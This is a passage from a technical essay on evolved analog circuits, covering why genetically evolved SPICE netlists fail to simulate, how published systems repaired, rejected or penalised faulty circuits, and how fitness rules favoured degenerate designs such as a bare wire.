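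If these faults are common, the surviving circuits should show signs of having avoided them, and there is weak evidence that they do. Koza and colleagues describe the final filters from four further runs of the basic task. All four contained redundant capacitors in parallel, and three also contained redundant inductors in series. The patent mentions no redundant capacitors in series or inductors in parallel. The evidence is weak because a lowpass filter naturally has inductors along the signal path and capacitors to ground, so selection for good filtering would favour the same pattern.

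### Ground, supplies and distant connections

Deleting wires is the second way to lose a solution. During growth, a bare wire is a component with two ends and counts toward the two or three connections each node must have. When growth ends, the program deletes all remaining wires and merges the nodes at their ends, so the simulator gets a different network from the one that obeyed the rule.

The GND function can make a circuit impossible to simulate. It replaces a component with two wires that meet at ground. If no later function turns those wires into components, both ends of the old component merge with ground. If two GND functions act this way on either side of an inductor, both of its ends become node 0, so its equation becomes 0 = 0 and the matrix is singular. GND and the function that creates an inductor each made up one in eight of the random function choices in the basic run.

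A capacitor that a wire bypasses completely does no harm, because capacitors contribute nothing to the operating point. One of the evolved filters contained such a capacitor and met the full specification, but the circuit could not have been simulated if the bypassed component had been an inductor.

GND also accounts for many circuits that can be simulated but do nothing. If it lands on the signal path and its wires are never turned into components, it ties the output to ground. In generation 0, no power reached the output of the median simulatable circuit, although the patent gives no reason for this.

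The VIA functions join distant parts of a circuit. Each one replaces a component with two wires and connects their meeting point to one of eight numbered layers. All points on the same layer become one node. Together, the eight VIA functions had the same chance of selection as GND. Two VIAs on the same layer can put a wire across an inductor or join a row of inductors into a ring. Neither function can detect this when it runs, because the fault depends on another branch of the program. Crossover can also create the fault by importing a VIA with the same layer number as one already in the tree.

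Amplifiers need a power supply, and the POS function connects a point directly to it, usually at +5 volts. If a POS and a GND end up at opposite ends of a wire, deleting the wire merges the supply with ground, and the circuit equations then have no solution. In the patent's amplifier run, GND and POS each accounted for a tenth of the random function choices, so one choice in five could contribute to such a short circuit. The patent does not report what share of the amplifiers failed.

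This short could not occur in the filter runs. The signal source sits behind a 1,000-ohm resistor that evolution cannot change, so at worst the evolved part can ground the far end of the resistor, which leaves a solvable circuit with zero output. The basic lowpass run therefore had only a few ways to fail. Its functions could isolate nodes between capacitors, put an inductor in a loop or connect both ends of an inductor to one node. The remaining failures must have been circuits that hit the memory limits or caused some other error in the program.

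### CUT and SAFE_CUT

CUT removes the component it acts on and stops growth at that point. A node that had three connections is left with two, which still obeys the rule, but a node that had two is left with one. Its remaining component then has a loose end, and the circuit cannot be simulated if that component is a capacitor. Koza's program rejected any netlist with an unconnected lead, even when the equations would have had a solution. Several CUTs can also detach a whole section of the circuit.

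The 98 per cent in the CUT run may not be due to CUT alone, because that run differed from the basic one in other ways too. It had subroutines and larger program trees, and its functions for ground and for distant connections were new versions that add a third wire between the node and the ground or layer. That wire can become a component, and if no other part of the circuit uses the same layer, the component has a loose end unless the program removes it. The run therefore had at least two new sources of loose ends, CUT and the third wire.

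Program size could matter as much as any single function, because one fault anywhere is enough to make the whole circuit impossible to simulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each growth step has a 5 per cent chance of leaving a fault that nothing later repairs. After 25 steps, 28 per cent of circuits would be free of faults, the same share as simulated in the basic run. After 76 steps, only 2 per cent would be, the same share as in the CUT run. Real steps are not independent, and later steps sometimes repair earlier faults, as in the two examples above. The calculation shows only that tripling the number of growth steps could raise the failure rate from 72 to 98 per cent, even if the chance of a fault at each step stayed the same.

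Koza's group later replaced CUT with SAFE_CUT, which removes a component only if the nodes at both of its ends have three connections. Each node then keeps at least two connections, so a cut cannot create a loose end.

This check looks only at the two end nodes, so it can miss other faults. For example, two components may be the only links between two halves of a circuit, with three connections at each of their four end nodes. Removing the first passes the check, and so does removing the second, because its own end nodes still have three connections each. The circuit is then in two pieces, and if one piece has no connection to ground, its voltages are undetermined. A single SAFE_CUT can also remove the only resistor or inductor at a node, leaving two capacitors, which block steady current. To guarantee a solvable circuit, the program would have to search the whole network after each cut,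 following only paths that can carry steady current.

### Building circuits from a list of instructions

In *A Parallel Genetic Algorithm for Automated Electronic Circuit Design*, Lohn, Colombano and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center tried to avoid most broken circuits by changing the encoding. Their genome is a list of instructions that an imaginary builder follows in order, starting at the input. Each instruction attaches one end of a component to the builder's current node. The "move-to-new" instruction connects the other end to a new node and moves the builder there. The four "cast-to" instructions connect the other end to ground, the input, the output or the previous node, without moving the builder. After the last instruction, a 1-microhm resistor connects the builder's node to the output.

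Nearly any list of such instructions gives a connected circuit, and so does any list that results from crossover or mutation. The decoder never has to check or repair the circuit, so decoding time grows only in proportion to the number of components. However, the language cannot describe every topology. A side branch off the main path cannot in general contain more than one node.

Transistors made this harder because they have three terminals. Lohn, Colombano and colleagues explain in *Towards Evolving Electronic Circuits for Autonomous Space Applications* that placing a transistor would give two new ends to build from, each needing its own builder, so the number of builders could grow exponentially. Many would finish with unconnected ends that the program would have to connect or prune. They chose instead to connect the third terminal as soon as the transistor is placed, to ground, a supply,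 the input, the output, the previous node or another terminal of the same transistor. With the base as the incoming terminal, this gives 52 configurations for one type of transistor. They left out connections from emitter to collector, which would short the transistor.

In these papers, a "valid" circuit is one with a properly connected graph. Lohn and colleagues note in a footnote that a valid circuit may still make no electrical sense, such as one with two different voltage sources in parallel. Legal sequences of filter instructions can cause subtler problems. Two capacitor "move-to-new" instructions in a row leave a floating node between the capacitors, unless a later instruction casts a suitable component back to it. Two inductor "cast-to-ground" instructions in a row put two inductors in parallel, which produces the singular matrix described in the previous section.

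The best evolved lowpass filter suggests that such problems did arise, because its schematic includes several 1-microhm resistors that Lohn and colleagues say they added to help the simulator converge. A filter run covered up to about a million circuits and an amplifier run covered 6 million, but neither paper reports how many could not be simulated. Their encoding removes loose ends, but the published results don't show whether its overall failure rate was lower than Koza's.

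### Strings of letters and lines of text

In Claudio Mattiussi and Dario Floreano's analog genetic encoding, the genome is a long string of letters. Certain short patterns mark a device, such as a transistor, and the letters that follow belong to the device's terminals. The decoder compares the letters of each pair of terminals and connects the terminals with a resistor whose value depends on how similar the letters are. If the letters are too different, it makes no connection.

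Every string decodes into some circuit, and a small mutation often changes only a few resistances. Because the links are resistors rather than ideal wires, an accidental link between a supply and ground draws current without making the circuit equations contradictory. But a terminal that resembles no other stays unconnected, so floating nodes are still possible.

SpiceMixer, the 2025 system that evolves netlist lines directly, has none of this machinery. Its weakness is that a line refers to nodes by name, and a name means something only alongside the other lines that use it. Suppose that one parent is the three-line filter from the first section, and that the other has two inductors, `L1` from `in` to `a` and `L2` from `a` to `out`, in place of the resistor. A child might inherit these lines:

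```
V1  in   0    dc 0 ac 1
L1  in   a    10m
C1  out  0    100n
```

Every line is correct, and both parents worked. But `L2` is missing, so `a` is a loose end and `out`, which now touches only a capacitor, is a floating node. Two parents may also use the same name for different nodes, and combining their lines then connects unrelated parts of the circuits. SpiceMixer normalises netlists before applying its operators, which makes a shared name more likely to mean the same thing, but a child can still lose the line that completed a path.

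The fixed parts of a circuit can keep it simulatable after such accidents. If the child had a load resistor from `out` to ground, as Koza's embryonic circuit does, `out` would have a path for steady current and SPICE would report an output of 0 volts. The missing line would then produce a degenerate circuit with an ordinary bad score. Part of the difference in failure rates between systems may therefore come from the surrounding test circuit rather than the encoding.

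*SPECS*, the 2026 system that evolves topology and sizing together, uses mutations that take the existing wiring into account. Unlike blind edits to lines, these mutations can avoid disconnecting a component by accident. But if they consider only whether nodes have connections, and not which connections carry steady current, they have the same limit as Koza's connection rule.

No published study has compared these encodings on the same task with the same simulator and counted failures by type, so they can be ranked only by the faults their rules allow. Lohn and Colombano's language allows the fewest dangling terminals, and line-level crossover allows practically every fault a text file can contain.

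### Valid circuits that do nothing

Papers on neural networks that generate circuits, such as AnalogGenie (2025) and AnalogToBi (2026), measure the same problem by reporting the share of generated circuits that are valid. AnalogGenie counts a topology as valid if SPICE can simulate it with default component sizes. The 28 per cent of Koza's random lowpass circuits that could be simulated were valid in much the same sense.

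Those circuits show how little validity means on its own. There were about 90,000 of them:

| Simulatable circuits in generation 0, ranked by fitness | Fitness | Hits out of 101 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 892.0 | 5 | no resemblance to a lowpass filter |
| 25th percentile | 610.1 | 34 | one inductor and one capacitor, almost no output |
| Median | 610.0 | 40 | 0 volts at every frequency |
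| 75th percentile | 401.0 | 5 | about 0.8 volts at every frequency |
| Best | 58.71 | 51 | close to 1 volt up to 100 Hz, then a gradual fall |

The 25th-percentile circuit is inferred to have a dead output because its fitness is almost exactly what a dead output would score. The 75th-percentile circuit beats the median only because its constant 0.8 volts is closer than 0 volts to the target at the 61 passband points. Even the best circuit is not much better than the three-line resistor-capacitor filter, which scores about 72. Every circuit a generator produces could be valid and still be no better than the median one.

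A high validity rate is still useful because every unsimulatable circuit wastes an evaluation. But for circuits with transistors, whether a topology counts as valid also depends on the component sizes used in the test. A topology that simulates with default values may fail after sizing, and one that fails the test might have worked with better values.

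## What did evaluators repair before running the simulator?

A program can fix some of the faults in the previous section by editing the netlist before simulation. This is netlist repair. Koza's 1997 paper describes a procedure with four steps, which come between the end of growth and the start of SPICE:

1. Delete the remaining wires and merge the nodes at their ends.
2. Remove components that have a loose end, and parts of the circuit that have no connection to the rest.
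3. Add a very large resistor, for example 1 gigaohm, between ground and every node that has no direct-current path to ground.
4. Replace like components in series or in parallel with one equivalent component.

### One faulty netlist, before and after

The netlist below uses the fixed source and load of the lowpass filter task. `W1` is a wire left over from growth. SPICE has no wire component, so the `W1` line shows only what the circuit-building program has in memory.

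```
V1   in   0    dc 0 ac 2
RS   in   a    1k
W1   a    b
L1   b    out  300m
L2   b    out  300m
C1   out  m    300n
C2   m    0    300n
C3   out  x    47n
L3   x    y    10m
L4   p    q    10m
C4   p    q    10n
RL   out  0    1k
```

Each of four faults would make the matrix singular at direct current. Node `m` floats between two capacitors, nodes `x` and `y` float together at the end of a loose branch, nodes `p` and `q` connect only to each other, and inductors `L1` and `L2` form a loop.

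Deleting `W1` merges node `b` into node `a`. `L3` has a loose end at `y`, so the program removes it, which leaves `C3` with a loose end at `x`. The program therefore has to repeat the check until it finds no more loose ends. `L4` and `C4` have no loose ends because they form a closed ring, and finding them takes a search outward from ground. Node `m` then gets its resistor, and the two parallel inductors become one of 150 millihenrys. Seven lines remain:

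```
V1   in   0    dc 0 ac 2
RS   in   a    1k
L1   a    out  150m
C1   out  m    300n
C2   m    0    300n
RG   m    0    1G
RL   out  0    1k
```

The repaired circuit is an ordinary lowpass filter with an output of 1/√(1 + (f/1500)<sup>4</sup>) volts. Its fitness is about 28 by the scoring rule in the first section, which is better than the 58.71 scored by the best circuit in the random first population of Koza's basic lowpass run. Without the repair, it would have received the penalty fitness.

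All of the steps leave a filter's behaviour unchanged except adding the resistor, which was not part of the evolved circuit. An ideal wire has no voltage across it, no current flows into a loose branch, an isolated ring cannot affect the output, and two 300-millihenry inductors in parallel are equivalent to one of 150 millihenries.

Removing a component with an unconnected terminal preserves the circuit's behavior only if the component has two terminals. A transistor with an unconnected collector still works as a diode between its base and emitter, so deleting it would change that behavior.

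### Combining components

Koza's group combined components for speed, since fewer nodes and inductors make a smaller matrix. This step also repairs a fault by removing loops of two inductors like those the PSS function creates. Without this step, the example would still fail after the other three.

The four steps leave some inductor faults in place. A ring of three inductors, with other components attached at each corner, has no two inductors in series or in parallel, so the program has nothing to combine. If merging nodes puts both ends of an inductor on the same node, none of the four steps as listed will delete it. If Koza's group applied the resistor step to every random circuit, floating nodes cannot explain why most of those circuits still failed, and inductor faults like these become more likely causes.

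The order of the steps matters too. In the example, `C1` and `C2` are in series until the program attaches a resistor to the node between them. Combining components first would have replaced them with a single 150-nanofarad capacitor, removing node `m` and the need for a resistor. With that order, a resistor would be needed only where three or more capacitors meet, or where a group of components floats as a whole.

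### Does the resistor have "no significant electrical effect"?

The 1997 paper justifies the added resistor with that phrase, but whether it holds depends on the impedance of the other components at the node. The magnitude of a capacitor's impedance is 1/(2πfC). At 1 Hz, the lowest frequency in the filter task, a 300-nanofarad capacitor has an impedance of about 530 kilohms, so a 1-gigaohm resistor in parallel with it makes no practical difference. But a 1-nanofarad capacitor has an impedance of about 159 megaohms, so the same resistor carries about 16 per cent as much current as the capacitor, which is not negligible.

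The resistor has almost no effect at the filter's output, so the paper's claim is right for this task. If `C1` and `C2` are both 1 nanofarad, the resistor adds a conductance of about 0.25 nanosiemens between the output and ground. The 1-kilohm source and load resistors already provide 2 millisiemens, so the output falls by about one part in eight million. Over all 61 passband points, that adds less than 0.00001 to the fitness.

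The claim fails when the output has no load. Suppose that a 1-volt source drives two equal capacitors in series and the output is the node between them. The ideal circuit gives 0.5 volts at every frequency, and the repaired one gives the following:

| Each capacitor | Impedance at 1 Hz | Output at 1 Hz after repair | Cut-off frequency, below which the output falls away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microfarad | 159 kilohms | 0.500 V | 0.00008 Hz |
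| 1 nanofarad | 159 megaohms | 0.498 V | 0.08 Hz |
| 1 picofarad | 159 gigaohms | 0.006 V | 80 Hz |

With picofarad capacitors, the repair turns a flat voltage divider into a highpass filter. If the task were to evolve a highpass filter with a high-impedance output, selection would reward the circuit for a response that comes from the added resistor.

Simulator manuals contain similar advice but recommend different positions for the resistor. SIMetrix's *Circuit Rules* suggests a high-value resistor, such as 1 gigaohm, between the floating node and ground. Cadence also suggests about 1 gigaohm, and one of its recommended positions is in parallel with the capacitor. The position can change the simulated voltage. With a gigaohm across each of two equal capacitors, the divider gives the correct 0.5 volts at every frequency. If the upper capacitor is 1 picofarad and the lower one 3 picofarads,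 the correct output is 0.25 volts, but at low enough frequencies the two equal resistors set it to 0.5. Different repairs can therefore give the same floating node different low-frequency voltages, and the original netlist does not specify which is right at direct current.

### A resistor that biases a transistor

The effect can be much larger in an amplifier. The following derivation uses the standard transistor equations, and no published run is known to have produced this circuit.

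For example, a pnp transistor might have its emitter at +5 volts, a 1-megohm resistor from its collector to ground, and its base connected only to the capacitor that brings in the signal. A pnp transistor conducts when a small current flows out of its base, but here the capacitor blocks any steady current. If the repair adds a 1-gigaohm resistor from the base to ground, about 4.4 volts appear across the added resistor and 4.4 nanoamperes flow through it. With a current gain of 100, the collector current is 0.44 microamperes. The small-signal voltage gain is the collector current times the collector resistance, divided by V<sub>T</sub> (25.9 millivolts), or about 17.

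SPICE could also solve the circuit without the added resistor, because GMIN connects the base to the other two terminals. But the base current would be about a thousand times smaller, and the stage would reduce the signal about 60-fold instead of amplifying it. A circuit built from the evolved design would not include the repair resistor, so the transistor's bias would depend on leakage currents that vary with temperature and between transistors. The problem is less severe with smaller collector resistors. At 1 kilohm, the same 0.44 microamperes produce a drop of only 0.44 millivolts, and the stage has no useful gain with or without the repair resistor.

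This depends on whether the repair program counts a transistor junction as a path to ground. If it does, the base has a path through the emitter and the supply, and the program adds nothing. If it follows only resistors, inductors and voltage sources, it treats the base as floating and adds the resistor.

The same difficulty affects any fixed conductance that is supposed to be too small to matter. Parish (2010), in *Behavioural Synthesis of Analogue Integrated Circuits*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Birmingham, lists the standard cures for simulator failures and asks which of them an evolutionary program can apply to every circuit. It can raise the iteration limits and give device models realistic capacitances, and it can use source stepping, although that lengthens the run. It cannot safely change GMIN for every circuit, because a value that is harmless in one may matter in another.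 The same reasoning applies to the gigaohm resistor.

### Repair as a simulator setting

Some simulators can make these repairs themselves. The RSHUNT option in ngspice puts a resistor from every analog node to ground. Vogt and colleagues say that 1 teraohm is usually enough and suggest trying 10 gigaohms or even 1 gigaohm in bad cases. Unlike Koza's repair, RSHUNT also adds resistors to healthy nodes, so every transistor base gets one whether or not junctions count as paths. The pnp base above would receive about 4 picoamperes at 1 teraohm, roughly what GMIN already supplies, and the full 4.4 nanoamperes at 1 gigaohm.

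Other simulators, such as Gnucap, add a conductance only where they find a problem. Cadence's Spectre does the same in a log posted on the company's community forum. For each node without a direct-current path to ground, it prints a notice that it has installed Gmin to provide one. An evaluator that reads only the output voltages will miss these notices, and the experimenter will not know which circuits the simulator altered.

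The ngspice option RSERIES puts a small resistor in series with each inductor. Vogt and colleagues suggest 0.1 milliohms. The added resistance handles inductor loops of any size, including the loop of three that Koza's combining step does not change. It also handles an inductor with both ends on one node, because its equation changes from 0 = 0 to R·i = 0, which fixes the current at zero.

However, RSERIES also allows a faulty circuit that SPICE would otherwise reject, one with an inductor directly across an ideal 5-volt supply. With 0.1 milliohms in series, the equations have a solution in which the inductor draws 50,000 amperes. No real supply could deliver that current, but the ideal source still holds exactly 5 volts, so the rest of the amplifier behaves as if the inductor were not there and the circuit could earn an excellent fitness. Evaluators that use RSERIES on circuits with power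 supplies therefore need to check the supply current as well as the output.

Adding a capacitor at each node to help transient analysis converge carries a similar risk. SIMetrix offers this as the CSHUNT option and warns that even a very small extra capacitance can upset the high-impedance nodes inside some device models.

### Reconnecting loose ends

A program can also connect a loose terminal to another point in the circuit instead of deleting its component. In Parish's system, as in Koza's, a tree of functions builds the circuit inside an embryonic circuit. Each function carries a set of numbers between 0 and 1. When the tree has finished building, a number attached to each loose terminal determines where that terminal connects. If the number is below 0.5, the terminal connects to a point the experimenter defined in the embryonic circuit, such as ground or a supply. Otherwise it connects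 to a labelled point in the evolved part or to one end of the original modifiable wire. Parish illustrates this with a highpass filter built around an operational amplifier, in which one loose terminal connects in each of these ways.

The numbers are part of the tree, so an offspring that inherits the tree also inherits the repair. Koza's program edits only the netlist. The tree keeps the instructions for the loose branch and will build it again in the offspring, where a new neighbouring part might make it useful. Parish's method uses every component, but connects some of them to places that no construction function chose. It also doesn't repair a node between two capacitors, which floats even though it has no loose terminal.

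*Automatic Design of Analogue Circuits* (Sapargaliyev, 2011), a doctoral thesis from Brunel University, describes a system that evolves lists of components by mutation alone. Each list is already nearly a SPICE netlist. When a mutation leaves a terminal loose, the program connects it to a node chosen at random, with every node in the circuit equally likely. If all the terminals of a new component land on the same node, the program picks again.

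The program then writes the netlist, adding a gigaohm resistor in parallel with every capacitor and a resistor of about a microohm in series with every inductor. Sapargaliyev calls these extra resistors R-support. They make almost any random network of resistors, inductors and capacitors solvable. In the filter experiments, no more than 0.03 per cent of the circuits were invalid.

Repair worked less well on transistor circuits. Up to 8 per cent of offspring still failed in Sapargaliyev's system, all because the iteration did not converge, which these rewiring rules could not prevent. PSPICE spent at least ten seconds on each failure, against less than a tenth of a second on an ordinary circuit. With 1,000 such failures among 10,000 circuits, a generation would take almost three hours instead of 15 minutes. Sapargaliyev wrote a separate program to monitor PSPICE and skip its slow default procedures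 when a simulation ran into trouble.

### Rejecting faulty circuits

Most systems reject or prevent these faults instead of repairing them. Sapargaliyev compared the rules of 20 earlier systems, 16 that used a simulator and four that tested circuits on hardware. Thirteen of the 16 followed the simulator's bans on floating nodes and inductor loops. The other three, all from Koza and co-workers, added gigaohm resistors to get around part of these restrictions. In one of the three, by Streeter and colleagues, as few as 2 per cent of circuits were invalid.

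Many systems also ban particular transistor connections. Sapargaliyev lists the common ones, including emitter to collector and base to ground, to a supply or to the output. Some of these bans are stricter than the equations require. The common-base amplifier, a standard circuit, uses a transistor with its base at ground, so a program with this rule would reject a useful design before simulating it in SPICE.

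Sapargaliyev compared rejection with repair on the lowpass filter task, using circuits made only of inductors and capacitors. The scoring was nearly the same as Koza's, but with 96 frequencies instead of 101. Both versions used a population of 20,000 and ran 39 times with different random seeds. The rejecting version searched around each new or mutated component, up to five nodes away for floating nodes and up to four components away for loops, and did not evaluate a circuit if it found a fault. The repairing version skipped these checks and used R-support.

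| | Rejection | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 39 best fitnesses | 0.0164 | 0.0126 |
| Best fitness in any run | 0.0041 | 0.0029 |
| Average generation in which the best circuit appeared | 59.2 | 62.7 |

Repair did better than rejection on average, and the gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, so the advantage is probably real. It is not large compared with the random variation between runs. When the runs are paired by seed, repair did better in 23 pairs and rejection in 16.

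Sapargaliyev gives two explanations for why repair did better. Repair left fewer circuits without a score, which made the effective population about 15 per cent larger, and it allowed circuits that the rejecting version could never have produced. The experiment does not separate these two effects. A third version that replaced each rejected circuit with new offspring until the population was full could have done so. If repair still did better, the extra variety would be the more likely reason. The results apply only to filters, where the support resistors have very little electrical effect.

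The best filter from the repairing version is ambiguous evidence for the variety explanation. After evolution, the program removed every support resistor that the filter could lose without reducing its fitness. Three of the 27 remaining components were support resistors, and Sapargaliyev reports that the circuit stops working properly without them. But between a 1-kilohm source resistor and a 1-kilohm load, a gigaohm in parallel with a capacitor or a microohm in series with an inductor can have little effect on the frequency response. More likely, removing one of the three makes the matrix singular, though the thesis does not test this. SPICE would then fail, and the pruning program would record the failure as a loss of fitness. If so, the filter needs the resistors only in simulation, and a physical version would probably work without them because real capacitors leak slightly and real coils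 have resistance.

### Which is better?

The case for repair is strongest at the start of a run, when most of the population is broken. If the program rejects every broken circuit, a nearly good filter with one floating node ranks no higher than a circuit with ten faults. If it repairs them, each gets an ordinary score, and the fitter one can have offspring, in which later changes may remove the fault permanently. The example netlist at the start of this section would be a valuable parent, but a program that rejects broken circuits would discard it for faults that barely affect its response.

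The argument for rejecting broken circuits instead of repairing them is that fitness then describes the circuit someone would build. The difference matters little for a filter with 1-kilohm terminations, but a great deal for a transistor biased through a repair resistor. A resistor across a capacitor is less risky than one from a node to ground, because it crudely models the capacitor's own leakage, while the resistor to ground represents no component in the design. For inductors, a microohm is unrealistically small, since a 150-millihenry coil would normally have at least several ohms. A realistic value would make the simulation both solvable and more accurate.

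An evaluator can also combine the two by repairing the netlist and then treating each added resistor as part of the evolved circuit, listing it in the final design and counting it wherever the fitness rewards small circuits. Builders can buy 1-gigaohm resistors. SPICE would then score the same circuit that appears in the design, and selection would favour versions without the extra part. This would not help with the microohm resistors, whose resistance is far lower than that of the wires around them, or with circuits that fail to converge, which still give the evaluator no voltages to score.

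## What score should a circuit get when its simulation fails?

Some circuits still fail after every repair, and the evaluator has to give each of them a fitness. Koza and colleagues describe a fixed penalty of 10<sup>8</sup>. They write that selection then rarely picks the failed circuits, which quickly disappear from the population.

In one version of the procedure, the program gave the penalty without starting a simulation to any netlist with one of these faults:

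- a voltage source or an inductor with both ends on the same node
- a component with an unconnected lead
- a node with no path for steady current to ground
- two nodes with no path between them

The 1997 repair procedure instead gives a floating node a gigaohm resistor, so the same netlist could get an ordinary score under that procedure and the worst possible score under the other. The list doesn't include loops of inductors, so circuits with such loops went on to SPICE and failed there.

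The program stopped a simulation and gave the penalty if a floating-point error occurred, which sometimes happened when transistor calculations overflowed or when setting up the output involved a division by zero. It also did so if SPICE requested memory more than 2,000 times or used more than 300 kilobytes, if a matrix routine received an invalid pointer, or if SPICE tried to free memory that it had never allocated. Invalid pointers and faulty memory calls are software errors, so some circuits may have received the penalty because they triggered a bug.

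### Does the size of the penalty matter?

The score a failed circuit should get depends on how the program picks parents. The patent refers to the default settings in Koza's 1994 book without listing them. The calculations below assume a common rule, in which the best of seven randomly drawn circuits becomes a parent.

A tournament uses only the order of the scores. In the lowpass filter task, the worst possible score for a correctly simulated circuit is 960, for an output of 0 volts throughout the passband and 1 volt throughout the stopband. Any penalty above 960 therefore has the same effect as 10<sup>8</sup>, so the mismatch between the stated penalty and the 10<sup>7</sup> that the patent's averages imply doesn't change a tournament's outcome.

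The size of the penalty would matter if the program picked parents with probability proportional to 1/(1 + F), another common rule. A penalty of 10<sup>8</sup> would make a failed circuit about 160,000 times less likely to become a parent than a circuit with no output, which scores 610. A penalty of 1,000 would make it only 1.6 times less likely. The 960 ceiling also applies only to this task. An amplifier's output can miss its target by many volts, so a penalty large enough for filters might rank a failed amplifier above a working one.

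Under tournament selection, the penalty's main effect is to help every circuit that simulates, however bad it is. A circuit that ranks exactly in the middle of the working ones wins a tournament if each of the other six circuits either failed or ranks below it. If p is the share of failed circuits, it wins with probability (p + (1 − p)/2)<sup>6</sup>.

| Share of circuits that failed | Where this occurred | Tournaments with only failed circuits | Chance that a middle-ranked working circuit wins a tournament it enters |
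|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | CUT run, generation 0 | 87% | 94% |
| 72% | basic run, generation 0 | 10% | 40% |
| 31% | basic run, generation 1 | 0.03% | 8% |
| 7% | basic run, generation 10 | practically none | 2% |

The middle-ranked circuit in generation 0 of the basic run output 0 volts at every frequency. It would have won two in five of its tournaments, compared with one in fifty if only 7 per cent of the population had failed. A high failure rate therefore weakens selection for good filtering, because circuits compete mostly on whether they simulate at all. This effect was brief in the basic run, where almost every tournament included a working circuit by generation 1. That supports the claim that failed circuits quickly stop being parents.

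A huge penalty also makes population averages nearly useless as a measure of progress. The patent gives a second series of averages, which falls from 1,054 in generation 0 to 16.5 by generation 30. They can't be averages of the basic run's working circuits, because the worst of those scored 892, and the patent does not explain the difference. The median score of the working circuits, along with the share of circuits that failed, would have been easier to interpret.

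### Poor circuits as stepping stones

A degenerate circuit avoids the penalty. Under the lowpass scoring rule, a circuit that outputs v volts at every frequency scores 610 − 260v, as long as v is below 0.97. The 75th-percentile circuit in generation 0 outputs a flat 0.8 volts, which gives a score of 402, close to the reported 401.

That flat 0.8 volts is puzzling. At very low frequencies, ideal inductors and capacitors between equal resistors should pass either the full 1 volt or nothing. Very large components could produce a different voltage, but they would also change the output at higher frequencies. The patent does not give the netlist. The cause could be an imprecise description or a simulation error, but no published source shows which.

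In this task, degenerate circuits are useful because one change can improve them a lot. A bare wire scores 350. Replacing it with a 200-millihenry inductor makes a simple lowpass filter that scores about 72, and the best inductance, about 400 millihenrys, lowers the score to roughly 58.6. A single capacitor of about 400 nanofarads across the output does equally well.

The basic run followed this route almost exactly. Its best random circuit had a 403-nanofarad capacitor and a few inductors too small to matter, and it scored 58.71. The best scores in the next four generations were 58.59, 58.56, 57.51 and 57.45, all close to the limit for one useful component. The best score then fell to 48.51 in generation 5 and 22.51 in generation 6. A good filter with two useful components scores in the twenties, like the repaired example in the previous section, so the run had probably found a second one.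 By generation 9 the best score was 5.75.

### The wire as a trap

The same bare wire can stall an amplifier run. A 2004 project to evolve commercial-grade amplifiers had to combine many requirements into one fitness score. In *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Jones and colleagues explain that if gain, bias (an unwanted constant voltage at the output) and distortion have equal weight, a plain wire immediately scores very well, because it adds no bias or distortion and fails only on gain. Almost any single change to the wire makes the score worse.

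Suppose each of the three errors runs from 0 to 1. The wire's total error is 1, all from gain. A crude one-transistor amplifier might cut the gain error to 0.7 but add a bias error of 0.5 and a distortion error of 0.3, for a total of 1.5. Selection would favor the wire, although the transistor circuit is much closer to a useful design.

Koza's group changed the weights. They gave a large reward for reaching even 10 decibels of gain, an output voltage about three times the input, which a single badly placed transistor can deliver. They also measured whether the output had the same shape as the difference between the two inputs, regardless of its size. The program measured 16 elements of fitness in five test circuits. Many were constraints that stopped affecting the score once the circuit met them. In one run, circuits with at least 10 decibels of gain and roughly amplifier-like behaviour appeared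 within generations 0 and 1.

They also extended the penalty to some circuits that simulate successfully. Their earlier runs had deliberately used as little electrical knowledge as possible, and had kept circuits that drew enormous currents or had no connection to an input, the output or a power supply. The 2004 program culled these circuits with a severe penalty. In the slides for a talk, *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Jones and colleagues (2004) describe this as going beyond their earlier handling of isolated subcircuits and dangling components. They argue that culling saves computing time and leaves more useful diversity in the population, but neither document compares runs with and without culling.

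The best circuit of the first run, from generation 120, met every requirement except that it drew 30 milliamperes from its supply, because the fitness function penalized the excess too lightly. A second run with a different scale for supply current met that requirement, but the inputs of its best circuit drew a bias current of 112 nanoamperes, above the limit of 80. The published schematic of the first circuit contains five 1-gigaohm resistors that Koza and colleagues do not explain. Their repair step adds resistors of the same value.

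Other work shows the same need for a limit on current. In one of the early NASA experiments, Lohn and colleagues scored amplifiers on gain, bias and linearity. Their best circuit had a gain of 85 decibels and used 8.17 watts, which would be more than half an ampere from its 15-volt supply. In later experiments, they added a 1-watt target to the fitness, and the best circuits from 25 runs with fixed targets used 0.69 watts on average.

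The later experiments also tested whether easy early targets help. One schedule started with a gain target of only 1 decibel and raised all its targets each time a circuit met them. Its best circuits had the highest average gain, 54 decibels, but they met only 1.16 of the four requirements on average, compared with 2.12 when the targets never changed. Rewarding a little gain early, as Koza's group did, may therefore work best when the other requirements also count from the start.

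Evolutionary runs were still getting stuck on a wire in 2026. *SPECS* compares several systems on circuits that compute mathematical functions, including the cube root of an input between −250 and +250 millivolts. A 1-kilohm resistor feeds the circuit and another loads its output, so a wire delivers half the input voltage. The fitness, which the runs maximise, is 1 − E, where E is the sum of the errors in volts at 21 points. Each error counts ten times if it exceeds 5 per cent of the largest target voltage.

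By this rule, a single 1-ohm resistor from input to output, the smallest the task allows, has an average error of 406.97 millivolts and a fitness of −84.464. *SPECS* reports exactly the same figures for the best cube-root circuit from GraCo-ES, a system that builds circuits step by step as graphs. That circuit had two components, and the average errors of the five GraCo-ES runs were almost identical. The exact match strongly suggests that all five runs ended with a wire or something equivalent.

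ACID-GE, which evolves strings that a grammar turns into netlists, may have had the same problem. Its average cube-root fitness over 50 runs was −75.95, about what we would expect if nine runs in ten had stopped at the wire. *SPECS* does not list the individual runs, so this is an inference from the average.

### Replacing failed circuits

A program can discard failed circuits instead of giving them a bad score, and generate new ones until the population is full. Refilling selects only for circuits that can be simulated. Every member then has a score from a successful simulation, so no tournament consists only of failures.

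Filling a population of 320,000 with circuits that simulate successfully takes about 1.1 million attempts if 72 per cent of random circuits fail, and 16 million if 98 per cent fail. The second figure is more than the CUT run needed to evolve a fully compliant filter. If most failures are wiring faults, a quick check of the connections can avoid most of these simulations.

Refilling can also bias the population towards small circuits, because each extra component is another chance of a fault. In the earlier example, with a 5 per cent risk at each growth step, a circuit grown in 25 steps is 14 times as likely to survive as one grown in 76. This bias follows from the arithmetic but has not been measured in any published run.

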